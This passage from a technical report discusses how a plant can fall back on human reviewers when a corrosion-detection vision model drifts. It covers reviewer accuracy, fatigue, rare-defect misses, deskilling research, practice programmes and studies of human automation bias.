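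Sewer inspection is probably the closest case to the pipe photographs, because sewer inspectors also judge camera images of pipes. *The consistency of visual sewer inspection data* (Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues, 2012) compared repeated inspections and repeated readings of the results. It estimated that inspectors miss about 25% of defects and report a defect that isn't there in a few percent of cases.

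Inspectors can have a high detection rate and still raise many false alarms. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts used in nuclear weapons for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. At the example site, the same false alarm rate would put 3,465 sound sections a week on the list for a visit. The study also tested whether inspectors' confidence ratings could show which parts needed another inspection, and found that this did not effectively improve accuracy.

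Detection depends heavily on how visible the defect is. For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built an outdoor frame that imitates a highway bridge, with known cracks between half an inch and more than five inches long. Eleven trained inspectors looking from the ground found 4% of the cracks, some of which were not visible from there. From a lift, eleven inspectors found 11% of the cracks in weathering steel, where rust had gradually covered them. On painted steel, the best of 30 inspectors found 60 of 70 cracks.

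People may also do much worse than a model that is working well. *Computer Vision System for Welding Inspection of Liquefied Petroleum Gas Pressure Vessels* reports that, in a batch of 1,000 vessels, the existing human-based inspection caught 47.5% of faulty items before welding and 59.0% afterwards, while the new vision system caught 96.3% and 94.0%. The system's developers made this comparison under the conditions the system was built for, so it doesn't show how people compare with a drifted model.

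If reviewers at the example site found only 75% of the corroded sections, as in the sewers, they could supplement the drifted model but not replace it. If engineers also kept following up the model's flags, the reviewers and the model together would find 95% of the corroded sections, provided they miss sections independently.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

Reviewers get worse during a long session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a curve from mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The paper accounts for this kind of decline when deciding which cases to send to a person, which Wang and Rachev do not. The decline may differ for pipe inspection, so the example site should measure its own by checking whether reviewers miss more known defects late in a session.

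At a minute each, 100 photographs take an hour and 40 minutes to review. That is close to the two-hour limit that See and colleagues recommend for continuous inspection. A reviewer who reviews photographs for five hours a day therefore needs at least three sessions, with other work or a break between them.

According to See and colleagues, time pressure also causes inspectors to miss defects, while too much time leads to false alarms. If the site's two reviewers tried to check all 10,000 photographs in their combined 50 hours, they would have 18 seconds for each.

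Reviewers may cut corners without being told to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts and decide which ones need a closer look. The longer their queue gets, the more likely a draft must seem to be wrong before they check it. At a plant, reviewers with a backlog might skim photographs of pipes that usually look sound. They would still read the target number of photographs, but recall would fall, and a supervisor who watches only the backlog would not notice.

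### Why people miss rare defects

People tend to miss things they rarely see, and defects are far more common in many inspection studies than in a plant. In the bridge study, inspectors examined 147 painted specimens with 70 cracks, while at the example site one photograph in 100 shows corrosion.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. According to eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this is partly because people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there as targets become rarer.

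Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared the same kind of search with targets in 40% to 60% of images and in 1% to 30%, mostly between 2% and 5%. They separated the ability to tell targets from other images, d′, from the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

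c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets the person reports, and F is the share of target-free images the person wrongly reports as containing one. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not change significantly.

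The table shows what such a shift could do at the example site. Both rows assume the same ability, d′ = 2.5.

| Evidence the reviewer demands (constructed) | Corroded sections found | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.21 | 85 of 100 | about 710 |
| c = 0.71 | 71 of 100 | about 250 |

Misses almost double, from 15 to 29, although the reviewer sees corrosion as clearly as before. False alarms fall, which could make the reviewer look more accurate to the engineers who visit the pipes.

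Experience seems to offer little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. But the size of the effect at a plant is uncertain. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, which seldom happens in real inspection. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, misses did not increase when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

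When the fallback begins, the example site's reviewers find corrosion in a much smaller share of the photographs they check. Corrosion appears in 19% of the photographs that the model flags, 1% of all photographs, and 0.2% of those that the drifted model passed. The site should therefore mix the flagged photographs in with the rest, without marking them, so that reviewers don't spend whole days on photographs with almost no corrosion.

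### When there are too few reviewers

A site with two reviewers has to choose which 3,000 photographs they review. The best order depends on how much harm a leak would do and how likely the pipe is to be corroded, which increases with the time since its last inspection. The next table groups the week's photographs by both factors. Its losses average 5,000 euros per miss, as in the sample rule.

| Pipes at the example site (constructed) | Photographs | Corroded | Loss per miss in euros | Expected loss per unread photograph |
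|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous contents, not inspected for two years | 1,000 | 25 | 11,000 | 275 |
| Hazardous contents, inspected recently | 2,000 | 15 | 11,000 | 83 |
| Harmless contents, not inspected for two years | 3,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Harmless contents, inspected recently | 4,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 4 |

If the two reviewers read every photograph of the hazardous pipes, they cover 88% of the expected loss, compared with 30% if they choose photographs at random. If they chose only by the likelihood of corrosion, they would read more photographs of corroded pipes (55 instead of 40) but cover only 61% of the loss. The drifted model can stay in use on the harmless pipes, but someone else would have to read the photographs it flags, which adds about six hours of work a week.

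A fixed ranking would leave the same pipes unread every time, so the plant should also limit how long any pipe can go unread before it moves to the top.

The plant can also reduce the number of photographs by inspecting low-risk pipes less often. If the example site photographed the harmless pipes half as often, the weekly total would fall to 6,500 and the site would need four to five reviewers. Less frequent inspection suits slow corrosion better than damage that can appear suddenly, and an owner can't extend an interval set by law or a permit.

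Borrowing staff from other departments or sites is faster than hiring, but it is unclear how much their experience matters. TU Delft's *Sewer Asset Management* reports the same results for experienced and inexperienced sewer inspectors. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking*, the journal article on the bridge study, found that experience and training both correlated significantly with the detection rate. The tasks differ, since a bridge inspector must know where cracks form and get close enough to see them, while someone reading images sees what the camera recorded.

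Inspectors' accuracy varies widely in either case. In *Accuracy of visual inspection of flood defences*, 22 inspectors examined four sections, and detection varied significantly between inspectors and between types of damage. On the weathering steel in the bridge study, six of 11 inspectors found no cracks, while the best found seven of 18. General tests are poor at identifying good inspectors. See and colleagues report that in research with more than 1,000 airport screeners, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy. A plant should instead test each candidate on a few hundred of its own photographs, including some with known defects, and choose on the results.

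The same test applies to contract inspectors. Before the model's performance declines, the plant needs an agreement with the contractor that covers how soon inspectors can start, which corrosion standard they apply and who checks their work. If a contractor called at the start of a six-week delay needs four weeks to send anyone, the plant has contract inspectors for only the last two weeks.

If none of this brings the workload within capacity, the plant has to reduce operation or stop the equipment. It should decide in advance what happens to photographs that nobody reads in time. *SARC* requires systems to refuse an action by default when no reviewer can respond within the available time, because approving it by default would remove the check whenever people are busy. Stage 3 of the sample rule applies the same principle by requiring staff to treat a photograph still unread after seven days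 as a possible defect.

### Labels for the replacement model

Manual review can also shorten the retraining delay, because each photograph a person inspects can become a labelled example. Wang and Rachev leave this effect out, but mention that labels from escalated tasks could speed up the AI system's recovery. In its test on steel surfaces, *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* describes a cycle in which people's labels improve the model, so they have less to label.

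Suppose engineers want to train the replacement model on 50 photographs of corrosion that the drifted model misses, not counting those they set aside for testing. Suppose also that when reviewers look at such photographs, they spot the corrosion in 85% of them.

| Reading plan at the example site | Model's misses found per week | Weeks to collect 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers, all photographs | 17 | 3 |
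| Two reviewers, 3,000 random photographs | 5 | 10 |
| Two reviewers, 1,900 high-risk photographs and the flags | 13 | 4 |

A site with too few reviewers may therefore also wait longer for its replacement model. Reviewing the high-risk group (the old or recently repainted pipes from the stratified audit) removes most of that extra wait. The engineers also need examples from other pipes, or the new model may do badly on them.

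How reviewers record their judgments matters as much as how many reviewers there are. *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the R4VR paper, suggests labelling every image "ok" by default until a person corrects it. This saves effort when someone looks at every image. But if two reviewers read randomly chosen images for six weeks, they would label 153 corroded sections correctly, and the training data would wrongly show another 447 as sound, 27 that they overlooked and 420 that nobody read. The software should record "read and sound" separately from "not read".

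Even careful reviewers mislabel some photographs. If they miss 15% of the corroded sections, engineers who use their labels will train the new model to pass similar sections. Having a second person check a sample of the photographs would show how often reviewers miss corrosion.

Labels are less reliable when reviewers can see the old model's output, because people tend to accept it. Suppose reviewers find 17 of the model's 20 weekly misses when its output is hidden, but only 10 when the screen already shows "no corrosion". Over six weeks, 60 of the model's misses would be labelled sound in the training data, instead of 18. The 42 extra errors are a tiny share of 60,000 labels, but half of the most useful examples for retraining would now repeat the old model's mistake. Retraining a model on its own mistakes can make it worse, as Abbassi and colleagues found when they retrained their bottle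 model on its own labels.

The same errors can make the return test unreliable. If the old model also influenced the labels on the test photographs, a new model that repeats the old model's mistakes will score well. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgment before they see the model's. If the two differ, an engineer can look at the photograph again and, if it is inconclusive, inspect the pipe.

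## Keeping staff able to take over

Seven reviewers are enough for the example site only if they can still recognise corrosion after years of the model doing most of the inspection. The assumed recall of 85% applies to reviewers who inspect regularly. They lose most of that practice when a model is used every day, and a plant may not find out how much skill they still have until they need to take over.

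### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in chemical and other process plants. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automatic system fails. Something is usually wrong with the process at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

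Operators can lose manual skill, judgment and awareness of what the equipment is doing. Manual skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Handling a wall-thickness gauge is the pipe inspection skill most likely to deteriorate this way.

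Telling a harmless rust stain from one that hides thinning metal takes judgment, which depends on knowledge that inspectors recall easily only if they use it often. According to Bainbridge, people also build this knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

It takes time to learn what a process is currently doing. Operators who controlled one by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge. At the example site, it would include knowing which lines the painters have reached, which pipes have temporary repairs and which stains have looked the same for years.

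Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by earlier studies and some anecdotes. In one anecdote, operators at an automated plant switched the process to manual during night shifts unless managers were present. Bainbridge links this to how much skilled people value their skill, including the confidence that they could take over if necessary.

### Doctors before and after AI

Most of the available measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The study compared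 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.062, then 0.063).

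Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had instead changed their habits.

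Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than these figures suggest, but the mix of patients may have changed. The two centres with the best initial results had the largest declines. This could be regression to the mean, since ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones.

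A change in habits is a more likely cause than a lack of practice, because the doctors still performed 47% of the later examinations without AI. Doctors used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less carefully even when the system is off. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting change in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm during an examination. In their Norwegian trial, thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

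| Examinations in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, which could easily be due to chance. A larger loss is also possible, because the trial's confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, or a detection rate of about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain after AI almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of those seven doctors, all with below-average rates before AI, performed 25 or fewer examinations in the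 final phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct if the decline is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A plant entering a fallback would want to know how quickly people recover, but the trial gives only one average for the final phase. For experienced doctors, the average examination in that phase came about four months after the average examination with AI, so the result doesn't show how well they did in their first week without it.

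A three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies also found no decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve in unaided examinations, while the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may gain skill naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

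### What carries over to inspection

None of the works cited here measured how well industrial inspectors detected defects unaided before and after a plant introduced a model. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) drew on two years of workshops and interviews with technology providers and manufacturers. They describe the loss of workers' expertise and adaptability as a major concern for industry, but did not test whether this loss had occurred.

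The colonoscopy results make it plausible that inspectors who have worked with a model find less without it. The size of the effect may be very different for inspectors, though. Doctors look at the whole examination even when AI is on, whereas nobody at the example site looks at the photographs the model passes, so inspectors there could lose more practice than the doctors did.

However, the site's engineers still see about 95 corroded sections a week among those the model flags, so they probably remain good at recognising the corrosion it detects. They see much less of the corrosion it misses, which they have to find during a fallback. This is conjecture, but a plant could check it by testing staff separately on defects its model found and defects it missed.

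Lost awareness should be easier to regain in inspection than in a control room. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, Bye (2026) expects human oversight to be easier in maintenance because engineers have more time to analyse the implications. Reviewers at the example site can spend a morning on pipe records before judging their first photograph.

Reviewers' recall is 85% and the drifted model's is 80%, so a loss of five percentage points would remove the fallback's advantage. The fall in doctors' detection rate in the Polish study may not apply to pipe inspection, but if reviewers' recall fell by the same proportion, it would drop to 67% (roughly 54% to 80% across the study's confidence interval). Replacing the model with these reviewers would then not reduce the number of misses.

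### What people need on the day

A handover can also fail when the people taking over are skilled. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analysed how transferring control between AI and a person could become unsafe at a nuclear plant. The person may take over too late, fail to complete the takeover, or take over without knowing the current state of the process. Someone without proper training may also misinterpret the signals that call for a takeover. The paper cites Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant where in 2010 an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod led to excessive power within about 40 seconds.

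An incomplete takeover at the example site would be slower but easy to overlook. If the night shift switches the model off for the third drone and the day shift thinks it is still on, nobody judges that drone's photographs until someone notices the gap. The supervisor should therefore keep a list that assigns every line either to the model or to a named person.

The reviewers also need the following things, most of which the plant has to prepare in advance.

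| Requirement | At the example site |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria and reference defects | The current corrosion standard, with photographs just above and just below the limit, including some of newly painted pipes |
| Inspection history | Each pipe's age, contents, repairs, last visit and earlier photographs |
| Physical access and lighting | Scaffolding or a lift on call, entry permits, lamps, and screens that show fine rust clearly |
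| Working tools | Software that opens every photograph without the model's output, and calibrated wall-thickness gauges |
| Current qualification | A passed reading test from the last three months, and any certificate that the law requires |
| Briefing on the model's failure | Examples of what it misses, the lines affected and the date of its last passed test |
| Authority to stop work | Written permission to halt work beside a suspect pipe while the plant manager decides what to do with the equipment |

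Software can block a manual fallback. If the review program opens only the photographs the model has flagged, seven reviewers can't read the other 9,500. The plant should test whether the program can open unflagged photographs before it needs the fallback.

The briefing should show how much evidence supports it. Three misses under blue paint don't prove that the model fails only there, and reviewers who expect rust under blue paint may search less carefully elsewhere. All reviewers should get new examples as engineers confirm them during the fallback.

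### A practice programme

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, practice on a simulator. Both are easy to arrange for pipe photographs, since reviewers can read some current photographs without the model and use stored photographs as the simulator.

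If people at the example site read 5% of the photographs without the model, they read 500 a week, which takes about eight hours and costs about 420 euros. If seven reviewers share the work, each reads 71 photographs in a little over an hour.

The 500 photographs contain only about five corroded sections, so each reviewer sees one about every ten days. Staff should therefore mix in photographs of known defects. With 30 stored photographs of corrosion added, each reviewer sees about five corroded sections a week, and the whole team spends only half an hour more. The stored set should include rare types of corrosion and examples that earlier models missed. Bainbridge similarly recommends using simulations to give people experience of rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee may not.

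Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. Engineers' visits usually show this for sections that the model flagged. Reviewers should get their results at the end of a session, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a stronger tendency to overlook rare targets.

If staff choose the 500 photographs at random, about 475 will be ones the model passed. Reading them can replace the weekly audit of 300 photographs, as long as engineers check suspected misses at the pipe and leave the stored photographs out of the audit figures. Practice then adds less than four hours a week to the site's existing work.

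Regular practice may not be enough to maintain reviewers' skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. A plant should therefore judge its practice programme by how many defects reviewers find rather than how many hours they practise.

A quarterly test can measure how well each reviewer detects corrosion. Each reviewer reads 250 photographs, 50 of them corroded, in about four hours with breaks between sessions. If the pass mark is 38 of the 50, a reviewer with 85% recall passes 97% of the time and one with 70% recall passes 22% of the time. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because someone who marked every photograph as corroded would find all 50. Anyone who fails should have more training and another test before the site counts them among its seven reviewers.

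The test probably overstates the share of defects reviewers will find in a real fallback. One test photograph in five shows corrosion, compared with one in 100 at the plant, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. A test with 50 defects at the plant's rate would require 5,000 photographs and more than 80 hours per reviewer. Adding photographs of known defects to reviewers' daily work, without telling them which ones, is a more practical way to measure performance at that rate.

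The test also doesn't show whether seven people can stop their other work and start reading tomorrow. To check this, the site needs an unannounced exercise of the full switch twice a year. The plant manager tells the shift supervisor that the model is out of use and asks for stage 2. The model keeps running in the background and an engineer follows up its flags, so pipes stay protected during the exercise.

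An observer records how long people take to start reading photographs, how many qualified reviewers arrive and whether every line has an assigned reader. Reviewers must find the acceptance criteria and pipe histories themselves. One reviewer should request a visit to a pipe that needs scaffolding, to test whether the site can arrange one. When the day ends, the supervisor uses prepared test results to hand the work back to the model under the switching rule.

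Seven reviewers should read 2,100 photographs in a day. If they manage only 1,400, the site can expect to leave about 3,000 unread in a full week of manual inspection. A one-day exercise can't show how tired people become by the fourth week, so the site should still watch for a decline in recall during a real fallback.

| Part of the programme | Hours a year | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly practice, 530 photographs | 460 | 23,000 |
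| Quarterly tests for seven reviewers | 117 | 5,800 |
| Two one-day exercises for seven reviewers | 112 | 5,600 |
| Saving on the weekly audit | −260 | −13,000 |
| Total | 429 | 21,400 |

If each miss costs 5,000 euros, the programme pays for itself by preventing five misses a year. Preventing that many in one six-week fallback would require raising recall by less than one percentage point. Nobody has measured whether a programme of this size achieves that increase.

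### New staff who never did the work by hand

Practice can maintain a skill only if the person once had it. Bainbridge reported concern in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had previously worked manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Writing about AI in nuclear plants, Bye likewise asks whether people who have only ever monitored or reviewed will be able to intervene.

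If 15% of the example site's reviewers leave and are replaced each year, then five years after the model is introduced, more than half of the team will have joined since its introduction. After ten years, about 80% will have.

These newcomers see little corrosion without the model's help. Suppose they need to judge 300 corroded sections before they can work alone. Seeing that many would take 20 weeks of reading photographs full-time without a model, about eight years with the 5% share alone, and a little over one year with the added defects.

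Working with the model doesn't necessarily teach the skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but showed no significant lasting gain after they stopped. They had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the result doesn't cover people who learned the work with AI from the start.

The site should train newcomers to judge photographs without the model before they use it. In one week, a trainee can read 1,500 stored photographs that include 300 corroded sections, judging each one before seeing the correct answer. The trainee should then visit some of the pipes with an experienced engineer and compare the photographs with the metal. The visits should include pipes that the model passed and pipes whose photographs were misleading.

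Experienced inspectors also know things that no manual contains, such as which supports collect water. Oppermann and colleagues recommend recording this tacit knowledge along with past cases, and keeping the records accessible to people rather than leaving the knowledge in the AI system. At the example site, each record could contain the photograph, the inspector's reasons and what the engineer found at the pipe. Staff need to start recording while the inspectors who remember the old work are still employed. Trainees should practise judging these cases, because reading about them teaches them less than making the judgment themselves.

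If too few people pass the tests despite this training, the plant should remove full manual inspection from its switching rule. It can instead schedule visits by qualified contractors or plan to shut down the equipment. Bainbridge considers automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where it is simple and cheap, but for many chemical processes it isn't.

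## How far people over-rely on a model they are meant to check

An inspector who can recognise corrosion may still miss it because a model has already passed the photograph. Most experiments find that some people look less carefully when working with a model that is usually right, or follow it when it is wrong. It is harder to estimate how many defects a plant misses as a result, because few experiments involved industrial inspection and some of the most striking figures compare people given bad advice with people given good advice, rather than with people given none.

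### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A reviewer at the example site who skims photographs the model has passed, and so misses a patch of blistered paint, is complacent if a closer look was worth the time. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, against other available evidence. A reviewer who notices the patch but moves on because the model has not flagged it shows automation bias.

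Researchers differ on how automation bias relates to complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the two terms interchangeably. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting easily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The three authors consider the weak form close to complacency and potentially negligent, and the strong form a handover of judgment to the system. A plant can't determine which form it has by counting missed defects, because both leave the same defects unrepaired.

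Either habit can lead to an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no prompt, or an error of commission, in which they follow a wrong prompt. At the example site, it would be an error of omission to overlook corrosion in an unflagged photograph, and an error of commission to send someone up a scaffold because of a flag when the photograph plainly shows a shadow.

Omissions do more harm at a plant, and the model's misses that lead to them may also be harder for people to notice. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Matzen and colleagues in which users had more trouble detecting targets the AI had missed than detecting its false alarms. One likely reason is that a false alarm, unlike a miss, gives people a particular spot to examine.

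Whether a missed defect counts as one error or the other depends partly on how the system displays its results. The Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC system grades apparently sound parts C, so a reviewer who accepts a wrong C is following explicit advice. At the example site, a reviewer who overlooks the same corrosion has seen only an unmarked photograph.

Researchers often measure over-reliance by asking people for a judgment before and after they see the model's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person then changed their answer. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance more broadly, as accepting incorrect advice.

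The two definitions produce different counts. Suppose the drifted model at the example site misses 20 corroded sections in a week. Reviewers identify 17 of them at first, but keep only 10 of those findings after seeing that the model passed all 20. The broad definition counts 10 cases of over-reliance. The narrow one counts 7, because the reviewers would have missed the other 3 without any model. But the narrow definition can also miss cases of over-reliance, because it requires a careful first judgment, which a complacent reviewer may never make.

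### The early experiments

Research on these errors began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist told some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of those pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Stein (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that some pilots in the same research programme shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not.

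In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the consistency of an automatic system's reliability affects the people who monitor it. In a simple flight simulation, the system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand, and had to step in when the system missed a malfunction. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. Volunteers with the constant system noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, and those with the variable system noticed 82%. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, this difference disappeared.

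A pipe model that has performed steadily for years resembles the constant system. Reviewers who only read photographs may still over-rely on it, even though they resemble the volunteers who had only gauges to watch. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, including reading scans for cancer and interpreting heart traces.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft whose gauges were always right, and some also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

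In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues published an experiment on mammogram reading with software that marks suspicious areas. Readers who saw the marks recognised roughly half as many of the cancers that the software missed as readers who worked without it. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually high share of these cancers. This experiment is closer to pipe inspection than the flight simulations are, because the readers had to judge one image that contained the evidence they needed.

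### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. Of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review, 11 were in healthcare, more than in any other field. The 35 studies date from 2015 to 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total. They most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with incorrect AI recommendations.

The largest drops in accuracy appear in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell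 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures overstate the damage if read as the loss caused by having an AI system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) states that the starting figure of about 80% is accuracy with correct advice. Correct advice had presumably raised that figure, so part of the fall is the loss of help. A comparison with unaided readers is needed to tell whether a bad model is worse than no model.

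Comparisons of that kind show losses that are still serious but much smaller than a fall from 80% to 20%. Stein reports a large randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased AI had a larger effect, lowering it to 11.3 points below their unaided baseline. In several other studies that Stein cites, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

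*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can both help and harm pathologists' judgements. Eight pathologists each judged 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once with a model's prediction and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their recall of invasive cancer was 82.7% without the model and 88.8% with it. The model's own recall was 84.6%.

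With the model's help, the pathologists still missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings. The model had also missed it in 19 of these, all on the same six slides. Eight pathologists read each slide, so the model's misses affected 48 readings, and the pathologists found the cancer in 29 of them, or 60%. When the model correctly detected cancer, they agreed about 94% of the time.

The same pathologists had found the cancer unaided in only five of the 19 shared misses, so not all of the misses can be blamed on the model. The others were mostly hard for everyone, with tissue cut at an angle or cancer hidden beneath a normal surface. If the pathologists had also found the cancer in those five cases when assisted, assisted recall would have been about 90% instead of 88.8%. The model had marked all six predictions as low-confidence, but Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists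 did not take this into account.

False alarms can mislead doctors as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Half the scans carried at least one false mark. According to Romeo and Conti, the false marks affected the radiologists' diagnoses, though the most experienced group remained the most accurate and stable.

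Some results show no over-reliance on the model. In breast screening, two readers often judge each mammogram in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI system with second readers who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI system. The second readers did not defer to the AI system, and they dismissed a few of its correct findings. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI system raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

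Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found no general automation bias. In one, participants followed advice selectively, when it matched stereotypes they already held, and the results of the other two also fit confirmation bias better. If this carries over to a plant, reviewers who already expect a line to be sound will be the quickest to accept the model's pass.

The review may make over-reliance look more common than it is. Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and left out studies of trust that did not address automation bias, so studies of other questions that found people relying sensibly are less likely to be included. They also excluded conference papers, where much computer-science work on reliance appears.

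### Evidence from inspection and control rooms

In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) studied a task much like the one at the example site. Participants did a simulated drone inspection of a bridge, either without AI or with an AI assistant that was 80% accurate. The researchers recorded biometric data and behaviour to find out what precedes a mistake.

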